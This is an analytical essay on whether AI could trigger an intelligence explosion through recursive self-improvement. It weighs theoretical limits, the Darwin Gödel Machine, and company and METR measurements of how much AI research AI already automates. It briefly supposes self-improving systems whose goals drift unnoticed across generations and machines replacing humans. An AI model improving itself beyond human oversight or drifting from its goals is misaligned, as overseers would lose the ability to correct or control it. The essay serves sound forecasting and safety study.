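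AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the same story into milestones in AI ability. For each one, the forecasters estimate how long humans would need to reach the next without AI's help, working only on software. They also estimate how much AI at that stage speeds up AI research. In a hypothetical case where AI makes research 20 times faster, a step that would take humans ten years takes about six months. In December 2025 the forecasters added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

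### The five premises

The three versions share most of their assumptions, and one can reduce these to five premises:

- **Headroom:** the limits on machine intelligence lie far above the human level.
- **Automation:** AI systems can do the whole work of AI research at least as well as human researchers.
- **Returns:** better AI adds research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find.
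- **Inputs:** compute, data and experiment time do not hold back a much larger automated research workforce.
- **Breadth:** gains in AI research ability and efficiency carry over to intelligence in general.

| Premise | What would defeat it, in Chalmers's terms | Where it enters Bostrom's model | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | A limit on intelligence near the human level | The physical limits at which the curve flattens | Possible |
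| Automation | Humans unable to build a better designer than themselves | The crossover | Feasible |
| Returns | Diminishing returns | How recalcitrance changes | Feasible; also possible, if every design meets the same difficulty |
| Inputs | A shortage of resources | The assumption that effort alone drives progress | Feasible |
| Breadth | A correlation obstacle | The single quantity *I* | Feasible, for an explosion of intelligence in general |

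Forethought's simulation models headroom and returns directly, and its first input assumes automation. It has no separate quantity for breadth, so a reader could accept all its numbers and still doubt that the resulting AI would be much better at medicine or diplomacy.

Even if all five assumptions hold, an explosion might not be near, because its timing also depends on how fast the process starts, which has to be measured. If the efficiency of AI software first doubled in ten years, and each later doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, progress would accelerate from the first day, but about 95 years would pass before a doubling took less than six months.

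None of the five premises is about value. The returns premise uses the word "better", but only to mean "more capable". A valid argument from these premises can conclude that an explosion would happen if nothing prevented it, but not that it would be good or bad. That conclusion needs at least one further premise about what is worth having, and usually a forecast of what very capable machines would do. Chalmers said he would not try to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad. He distinguished how good the resulting world would be for a particular person and those they care about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint, since the two can differ. He wrote that replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad for the humans, but that someone who ties the value of a life to its intelligence and complexity could argue that it was good from the neutral standpoint.

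### When one premise fails

Recursive self-improvement in the mild sense, where AI helps to build better AI, can survive the failure of any one of the five.

If the headroom premise is false and intelligence cannot rise much above that of the best humans, AI systems could still take over research and enormously expand the workforce, but no machine in it would be much more intelligent than a gifted person.

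Years of research could fit into months even without full automation. Automating nine tenths of the work would make research ten times as fast, so two years of progress would take about two and a half months, provided that chips and experiments can keep up. If people still do a third of the work, though, research can go at most three times as fast.

If returns are too weak to sustain an explosion, automation brings a burst of progress that then fades. Each generation of AI still improves on the last, but by a smaller amount, as in Chalmers's example of a series in which each gain is half the one before. The burst could still be large if the first gains are large.

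If the inputs premise fails, the software loop can't speed up without more chips. The slower loops through chip technology and chip production could still run, so progress might keep accelerating, but only as fast as construction allows. Forethought calls an explosion driven by all three loops "full-stack". It thinks such an explosion would involve countries with a strong industrial base, such as China and the Gulf states, more than a purely software explosion would, and would spread power more widely across industry.

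If the improvements were not broad, the result would be AI that is extraordinarily good at making AI more efficient but only moderately better at everything else. MIRI asks whether a cascade of improvements in programming would also improve, say, an AI's grasp of physics and psychology, or leave those abilities far behind. It thinks this question, among others, matters more than whether intelligence is one quantity.

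An opponent who refutes one premise rules out only the kind of explosion that depends on it, and still has to say how fast the other kinds could happen.

### What AI researchers make of the argument

The blog entry *intelligence explosion* (2018) reports a 2017 email survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Half of the respondents thought an intelligence explosion "unlikely" (24 per cent) or "quite unlikely" (26 per cent), 21 per cent called the chance "about even", and 29 per cent thought it "likely" (17 per cent) or "quite likely" (12 per cent). The survey doesn't show which premise the doubters rejected. It also predates language models that could write useful programs, so it is poor evidence of what researchers think in 2026.

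Interviews are more useful than percentages for understanding researchers' reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building ever more advanced AI, ever faster, with exponential growth in capability and eventually no need for human intervention. This definition is stricter than "years of progress in months" in that it removes people from the process, but looser in that exponential growth can be slow.

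The sample cannot show how common any view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only one in seven agreed. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten more through professional contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably overrepresents people already interested in the subject. One author alone identified the themes, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for some of the charts. The paper is also inconsistent about how many participants were outright sceptics. In one place, two clearly dismiss the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but in another, all but one acknowledge the possibility.

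Within those limits, hardly anyone called the process impossible. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet in 16 of the interviews, participants doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive, so many of them must have held both views. These views are compatible, since a risk may be urgent even if its worst version is unlikely. Several participants worried mainly that faster research would bring every other danger from AI sooner.

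Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants' explanations for this split give about equal reason to doubt each side. Company researchers have seen firsthand how earlier objections failed, but the companies attract believers and depend on investors. Academics have seen decades of broken promises in AI, but their profession rewards criticism, and one said that bringing up the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

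The doubts were mainly about the inputs and automation premises. Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants, including some optimists, distinguished carrying out research from deciding what research to do, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that current language models could not produce an idea that changes the whole field, partly because even experts can't recognise one in advance. But the student also expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pretraining within a year or two, which may be enough for the software loop. Two others thought ideas were easy to come up with but hard to judge. A researcher at one of the leading companies similarly asked whether a model can judge its own answers. The researcher said that models could not do this until recently, and that once they can,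 human time will stop being one of the main limits on progress.

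## Can a system in principle keep building better systems?

An intelligence explosion doesn't require certainty that every new machine is better than the last, or perfect solutions to every problem. Several results in logic and computer science rule out things like these, but they don't show that an explosion is impossible. Physics sets a limit, so no chain of improvements can go on forever, but the headroom premise only requires that limit to be far above human ability.

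Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected many of the arguments and wrote that even the possibility of recursive self-improvement was unproven. His definition requires software to keep getting better at improving itself and never meet diminishing returns. An intelligence explosion could produce years of progress in months without meeting that definition.

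### Does a machine have to prove that its successor is better?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, designed a self-improving program called the Gödel machine. It has a description of its own code and of its goal, and it searches for a proof that some change to the code would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

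The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Martin Löb extended this result by showing that such a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that accepts a successor only after proving the successor's reasoning sound therefore can't accept one that reasons in the same formal system. It may be able to accept one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

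Rice's theorem raises a similar difficulty. No single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given feature of behaviour, unless all programs have that feature or none do. Some programs would be more intelligent than their predecessors and others wouldn't, so no general test can tell which are.

These theorems don't rule out a system that keeps building better systems. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop running, yet any programmer can see that a program for adding ten numbers will stop. A designer likewise needs to find and recognise only one better design, and doesn't need a test that works on every conceivable design. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no procedure can settle in every case whether a change is an improvement. It also constructs programs that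 simulate and rewrite their own code, so self-reference is not in itself an obstacle. These programs rely on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can obtain a complete copy of its own code and compute with it.

A machine can also test its designs, as engineers do, instead of relying on proof. Tests sometimes mislead, but a chain of improvements can survive some wrong choices. Suppose a right choice makes a system 10 per cent better, a wrong one makes it 10 per cent worse, and one choice in ten is wrong. After fifty rounds, with 45 gains and 5 losses, the system is about 43 times as good as at the start. These invented figures assume that every mistake does only a little harm. Yampolskiy worries about mistakes that build on one another. Harmless-looking bugs could accumulate over the generations, as mutations do, until the system breaks down or starts misjudging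 its successors. A change in the system's goals could go unnoticed in the same way. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle to guaranteeing that the hundredth machine still has the first one's goals, but a much smaller obstacle to making it more capable.

Yampolskiy also asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and how a system could test for intelligence above its own level. Such judgments are sometimes easy: a weak chess player can see which of two strong programs won a match, and an engineer can see that a new training method reached the same score with half the compute. But if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, an improver has no way to know whether a change helped.

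The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI on ordinary computers can never lead to superintelligence, because an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes something no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied in 2012 that mice, apes, average people and Einstein may all be doing ordinary computation, and that Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the limit of the intelligence such computation allows.

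Yampolskiy sketches an even shorter proof. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, and then changes itself so that it can. Since the program made the change itself, it could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But by that reasoning, a newborn who grows up to be a surgeon could always perform surgery. An intelligence explosion is about what machines can do by a certain date, and the proof leaves out time.

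### Do hard problems stop the chain?

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that no realistic computer could solve large ones exactly. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, used this to argue against Chalmers that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. A likely example is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list without travelling more than a given distance.

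McDermott's version of an extendible method must produce a series of programs, each of which quickly solves every problem of a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, with the size growing at each step. If P and NP differ, no method can do that. Muehlhauser and Salamon accept that P and NP probably differ, but answer that an explosion requires only a program that improves until it vastly outperforms humans, who can't solve these problems quickly either. McDermott agreed with their reply when they sent it to him.

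McDermott also objected that the gains might shrink with each step. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes a minimum gain at every step, so the disagreement is then about whether real systems would achieve that minimum. He also needs an extendible method only for the short step from human-level AI to something slightly better, because he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods.

Hard problems could still make extra intelligence less useful. If the time needed to find the shortest route through a set of cities doubles with each added city, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that such arguments ignore additional resources, the constant factors that theorists leave out, and the large rewards that small advantages in intelligence can bring. An approximate solution can also be enough. For example,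 a delivery company only needs a shorter route than its competitors find.

### Can a system learn from its own output?

A program that runs in isolation can't add much information to itself. Matt Mahoney calculated the limit in a proof that Yampolskiy reports. Let P₁ be a program that writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on. Anyone who has P₁ can reconstruct the *n*th program by running the chain and stopping at *n*. A full description of the *n*th program therefore needs only P₁, some fixed instructions and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so apart from the fixed instructions, the millionth program contains at most about 20 bits more information than the first.

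The calculation is correct, but information in this sense is a poor measure of ability. DeepMind's AlphaZero started as a short program containing the rules of chess or Go and a learning procedure, and played against itself until it was far better than any human. Apart from the random numbers it used, the finished player contains hardly more information than that program. Its skill came from computing what the rules implied. Yampolskiy also compares a self-improving machine to a perpetual motion machine, but nobody has found a conservation law for intelligence like the one for energy.

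Language models are a harder case because they learn from text, which has no rules that determine a winner. If developers train one model on another's output, a third on the second's, and so on, the models degenerate. Each is trained on a finite sample, from which unusual phrases and rare facts tend to drop out, so the next model can't learn them. Shumailov and colleagues described this in 2024 as model collapse. Zhang and colleagues also cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of model-generated data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

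A model can learn from its own output when a filter selects the correct answers. Suppose a model writes a hundred programs for a task, a computer runs them all, and three give the right answer. The test results are new information, and training on only those three programs can teach the model something that training on all hundred would not. Developers already train models on mathematical and programming problems in this way. Where no computer can check the answer, experiments can, though usually more slowly.

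Gains have been short-lived without a filter. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and its gains level off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 finding that models without outside feedback couldn't correct their own reasoning errors and often did worse after revising. Those models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

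### Is there a threshold that machines can't reach?

The mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things have evolved into more complicated ones. He proposed that machines above a critical level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive", while machines below that level can build only simpler ones.

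AI researchers use the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a learning program could improve itself without limit. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) gives their reasons. Fifty years of attempts had all stalled, including Eurisko, which came closer than most. Chimpanzees can learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People don't improve themselves exponentially either.

Hall nevertheless concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, because the scientific community already does it. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the community eventually replaces those assumptions, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. Anyone who can build a machine with the abilities of a scientist can build a community of such machines, which would be above the threshold. The argument is convincing about the threshold but weaker about whether improvement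 can be unlimited, since modern science is only a few centuries old and has drawn on ever more people.

Hall expected a slow takeoff because he thought AI would first have to reach the level of research scientists and then form a community. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. But programming was among the first professional skills AI acquired, and a company can start thousands of copies of a model at once. His reasons for expecting a slow takeoff therefore look weaker now.

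Another worry is that a system has to understand itself before it can improve itself, and that this gets harder as the system gets more complex. Yampolskiy remarks that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language model would have to simulate its own workings and evaluate changes to them to achieve complete, autonomous self-improvement, and they find no evidence that present models can fully do so. But developers improved language models for years without knowing in detail how the networks work, by changing the training procedure and measuring the result. An AI could do the same, and it would need to understand the training code far better than the billions of numbers that training produces.

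### Can intelligence grow on its own?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He claimed that intelligence doesn't reside in the brain alone, because a mind fits a particular body, environment and culture, and most of what a person can do comes from tools and knowledge that other people built up. A better brain alone would, in his view, achieve little. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human brains work far better than those of other primates in a huge range of settings, even on the Moon, for which evolution never prepared them. Hall makes the same comparison, noting that humans have almost the same genes as chimpanzees, but that at the 2007 birth rate about eight hours of human births would match the entire chimpanzee population.

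Chollet is right that a solitary mind without tools or data would not get far, but an AI company's automated workforce would have many members, the company's chips and much of what humans have published. His objection gives more reason to expect shortages than to conclude that systems can't keep building better ones.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more precise case that a mind can't improve far by modifying itself. He treats prediction as an essential part of intelligence, and models it with Bayes's rule:

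P(*H*|*D*) = P(*D*|*H*) P(*H*) / P(*D*)

Here *H* is a hypothesis and *D* is the data. The left-hand side is the probability of the hypothesis given the data, and P(*H*), the prior, is its probability beforehand. Benthall lists four ways a system might predict better, each with a limit. It can calculate the formula more accurately, but only until the result is exact. It can calculate faster, but only as fast as its hardware allows. It can't choose a better prior, because any good reason for the choice would itself come from data. It can collect better data, but then it depends on the outside world, where the search may take more resources as it goes on.

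Benthall acknowledges that this isn't decisive. Perfect calculation is a limit, but he doesn't show that present systems are anywhere near it. Exact calculation takes so much computation for realistic problems that approximations could keep improving for a very long time. He is also too strict about priors. Developers who redesign a neural network change what it will conclude from the same data, which amounts to giving it a better prior. They choose the redesign by running experiments, which could be called learning from data, but those data come from inside a data centre.

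### How high are the ceilings?

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Rough estimates for the human brain centre on about 10¹⁵, give or take a factor of a hundred or more. Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's computer, which would have to turn its whole mass into energy, but a machine could fall far short of his limit and still far outpace the brain. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a reply to the sceptical computer scientist Toby Walsh, adds that limits so distant might make no difference to what people would see.

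But more computation doesn't help with everything. Researchers worked out perfect play in checkers in 2007, and no program can improve on it. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a forecast by only about twenty days. A superintelligence might therefore be little better than people at some kinds of prediction. That would limit its power in the world, but designing better AI doesn't require predictions of that kind.

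The best evidence that machines could far surpass humans comes from speed and numbers. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses. Even if it never had a thought that a human genius couldn't have, it would be far beyond any human. Hall suspected that machines would surpass people only in this way. If human intelligence is already general enough to learn anything that can be learned, machines may be faster and hold more information, but their intelligence won't be of a different kind.

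Evidence about quality is harder to find. Programs play chess and Go far better than any human. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). If the proof is right, many AI agents together have gone beyond what human experts had managed in one demanding field, but this would not show that any single agent has a better kind of mind.

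Ord points out that an explosion may stall well below the limits of intelligence. The headroom premise concerns the best possible machine, but a real chain of improvements starts from a particular kind of chip and algorithm. With fixed chips, the software loop can go no further than the best program those chips can run. If every system in the loop is a neural network that learns in roughly today's way, that design also limits the loop, unless one of the systems produces a different one.

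Yampolskiy's 2015 paper has an example of self-improvement that soon reaches a limit. A supercompiler is a program that makes other programs faster. If it works on its own code, it might gain 20 per cent in speed the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. It stops improving because its method can't find any more improvements, not because it has reached a physical limit.

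### What has a self-improving program done so far?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read, edit and run files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite its own program in response to its failures, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a poor version sometimes has excellent descendants.

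Its developers reported in 2025 that the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems it was tested on from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system made less progress when the same agent did all the rewriting, which suggests that the agents were also getting better at improving agents.

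The language model behind these agents never changed, and people chose the benchmarks and the rules for selecting agents. The gains came from changes such as better tools for editing files. Zhang and colleagues find that even the most sophisticated systems of this type depend on outside benchmarks and human-made criteria. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can also affect its own language model, since some of the algorithms it works on help train that model. Klainerman grants that such systems can improve some of the machinery they learn with, but thinks they are nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

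He compares the problem to making life in the laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but not a set of components that sustain one another. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that partial successes add up to a working whole. But AI developers have an advantage over the chemists, because their loop already works with people in it. They can hand over one task at a time and check whether the loop still works.

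Present systems optimise a measure that people supply, and Klainerman asks what measure could have led from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity. Evolution offers a partial answer, since it selects only for reproduction yet produced brains that invent theories. But it took billions of years, so it is no evidence that a machine could do the same in months.

### Weak, sustained and explosive self-improvement

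Weak self-improvement, in which a system makes itself or its successor somewhat better, is possible. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has already done it.

As far as anyone knows, self-improvement could continue for a great many generations. No AI system has managed it without people supplying the tests, but science and evolution both show that improvement can continue for a very long time. Diminishing gains need not end it. As Yampolskiy notes in his reply to Walsh, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes every finite number, although each term is smaller than the last. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. A machine that improved like this would keep getting better until it reached a physical limit, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

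An explosion also requires many improvements in a short time, and the theorems don't show how long an improvement takes. AI systems can almost certainly become faster and more numerous. They can probably become better in quality too, though the evidence for this comes mostly from games and mathematics. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible, and any argument that one won't happen has to rest on how much of the research AI can do, how quickly the gains shrink, or how soon chips and data run short.

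## How much of AI research can AI already do?

The automation premise requires AI systems to do all the work of AI research. In late 2026 they could not yet do this, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed they could. AI systems wrote most of Anthropic's code and ran many of its experiments, but people still chose what to study and decided which results to believe.

### From writing code to choosing questions

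CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get chips. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and prepare data. There is no agreed list of tasks more detailed than this. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has proposed one so that researchers could sort surveys and usage logs by task. It would be modelled on O*NET, the American database of what workers in each occupation do.

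AI has gone furthest in writing code. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 and more than 90 per cent by September, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites the company's filing with the American financial regulator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the May figure counts lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. That figure may be slightly too low, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The bigger weakness is that it measures who typed the code, so an engineer who dictates every function to Claude adds as much to Claude's share as one who only gives it a goal.

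The rate at which Claude finishes a coding session without needing correction is a better measure of its independence. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. However, another Claude model judges which sessions succeeded, so any mistake that Claude models tend to overlook inflates the figure.

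Anthropic also tests how well each new model can run and refine experiments. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model, and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result doesn't represent a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, which many research questions don't have.

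In April 2026 the company published a project in which Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the agents by how much of a performance gap they closed:

share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. That is about ten times the 80 hours two people work in a normal week, but a company that can run many agents at once will care more about the cost. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

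Research also involves many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher chose a poor next step, and had Claude models suggest one after seeing only what had happened up to then. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude could therefore give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck, but these results are far from showing that it should direct the research.

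Evidence that AI can do research is weakest for choosing questions and judging finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished conference papers, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering and completed both projects, but the papers' original authors, who were experts in those questions, rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that did acceptable work half the time would still have a one in four chance of failing both.

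AI does some kinds of judging on a huge scale. CSET describes how developers use language models to filter training data and grade solutions to problems, work that once needed people. Deciding whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug is harder for AI, and Anthropic lists "which results to trust" among the things people are still better at.

Anthropic argues that this missing judgement may matter less than it seems, because ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude now does well. The argument has some force for the software loop, because many modest gains in efficiency can add up. However, a company with thousands of modest ideas still needs judgement to decide which ones deserve an expensive test at full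 scale.

### How the companies measure automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

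According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work Anthropic assessed in August, up from 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

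If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, so the figure doesn't mean that research is a quarter of the way to full automation. The share can also rise without Claude replacing anyone, if Anthropic uses it for work that no one would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made to a class of software errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, so presumably no one would have done it.

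Spending is harder to inflate with generous ratings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of an AI company's research budget goes to capital rather than labour. Anthropic's filing includes a roughly comparable measure. The value of the company's internal use of Claude first exceeded its monthly personnel costs in April 2026, and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. But the filing values that use at the prices customers pay, which may be well above what it costs Anthropic. It also excludes share-based pay from personnel costs and counts the use of Claude outside research, in departments such as sales.

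OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include choosing the tasks, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. An agent that succeeds with help still saves time, but a company can't leave it to work unsupervised.

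OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with heavier use of Codex, its coding agent. But OpenAI had far more chips by then too, which it says makes the cause uncertain.

### How long a task can AI finish alone?

METR has the best-known outside measure, called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agents' results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises. One way to write such a curve is

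chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, which may differ from how long the agent works. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, compared with seven in the earlier trend.

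METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers more useful for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. It is always much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. If *k* is 1, for example, it is a quarter as long, so a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours means an 80 per cent horizon of three hours. Reliability matters especially in research, where one step builds on another. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 80 per cent of the time, and never notices a mistake, gets all ten right about 11 per cent of the time.

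By the spring of 2026, the best models were too capable for the test to measure accurately. METR found that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Even after an update in January, only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, up from 14. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its limit lies, so we can't tell from this test whether the trend has since continued or slowed.

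The tasks also have clear criteria for success. CSET calls real work "messy" when it is vaguely specified, when it depends on a lot of background knowledge, or when success is hard to measure. A 12-hour horizon on clean tasks is weak evidence that AI can do 12 hours of work deciding what a research team should do next.

Earlier tests went out of date just as fast. In RE-Bench, another METR test, AI systems and people attempt the same self-contained research problems. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, reported that AI did better than people for the first two hours, then fell behind. It quoted Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who thought AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks on its own. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

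### Do people know how much AI helps them?

Anthropic's employees believe that AI makes them much more productive. In March 2026 the company asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. By October, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that they produced around 12 times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

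Answers like these can be badly wrong, as METR showed in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

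The AI tools used in the first trial are now old. METR later ran a larger follow-up and described the new data in February 2026 (see METR's *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). Developers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 per cent less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial.

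AI company staff may gain more than these volunteers, since they have better models and know how to use them. But we have no reason to think they are much better at estimating their own gains. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR dismissed the October polls as very weak evidence, and Anthropic itself suspects the fourfold figure from March is too high.

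### Why more code is not proportionally more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the company's filing, the figure was more than 45 times. If the two figures measure the same thing, code merged per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but nobody claims that AI progress sped up by that much.

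A simple model shows why the two can come apart. Suppose coding takes up a fraction *a* of a project's time, and AI makes it *s* times as fast while the rest of the work stays the same. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

If coding was half the work, the project can never go more than twice as fast, however large *s* becomes. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, points out that a strict bottleneck of this kind would also limit how much code people produce, since they couldn't finish projects any faster. Anthropic's engineers have gone far beyond a factor of two. Either coding was much more than half of their work, or AI has also sped up the rest, or they now write a lot of code that adds less to progress than the old code did. (Kwa builds a fuller model on these lines, but says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.)

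If extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, for example when an engineer builds five versions of a tool instead of thinking hard about which one to build, progress might instead grow as a power of the amount of code. With an invented exponent of 0.2, 8 times as much code gives 8^0.2, or about 1.5, times as much progress, and 45 times as much code gives about 2.1 times.

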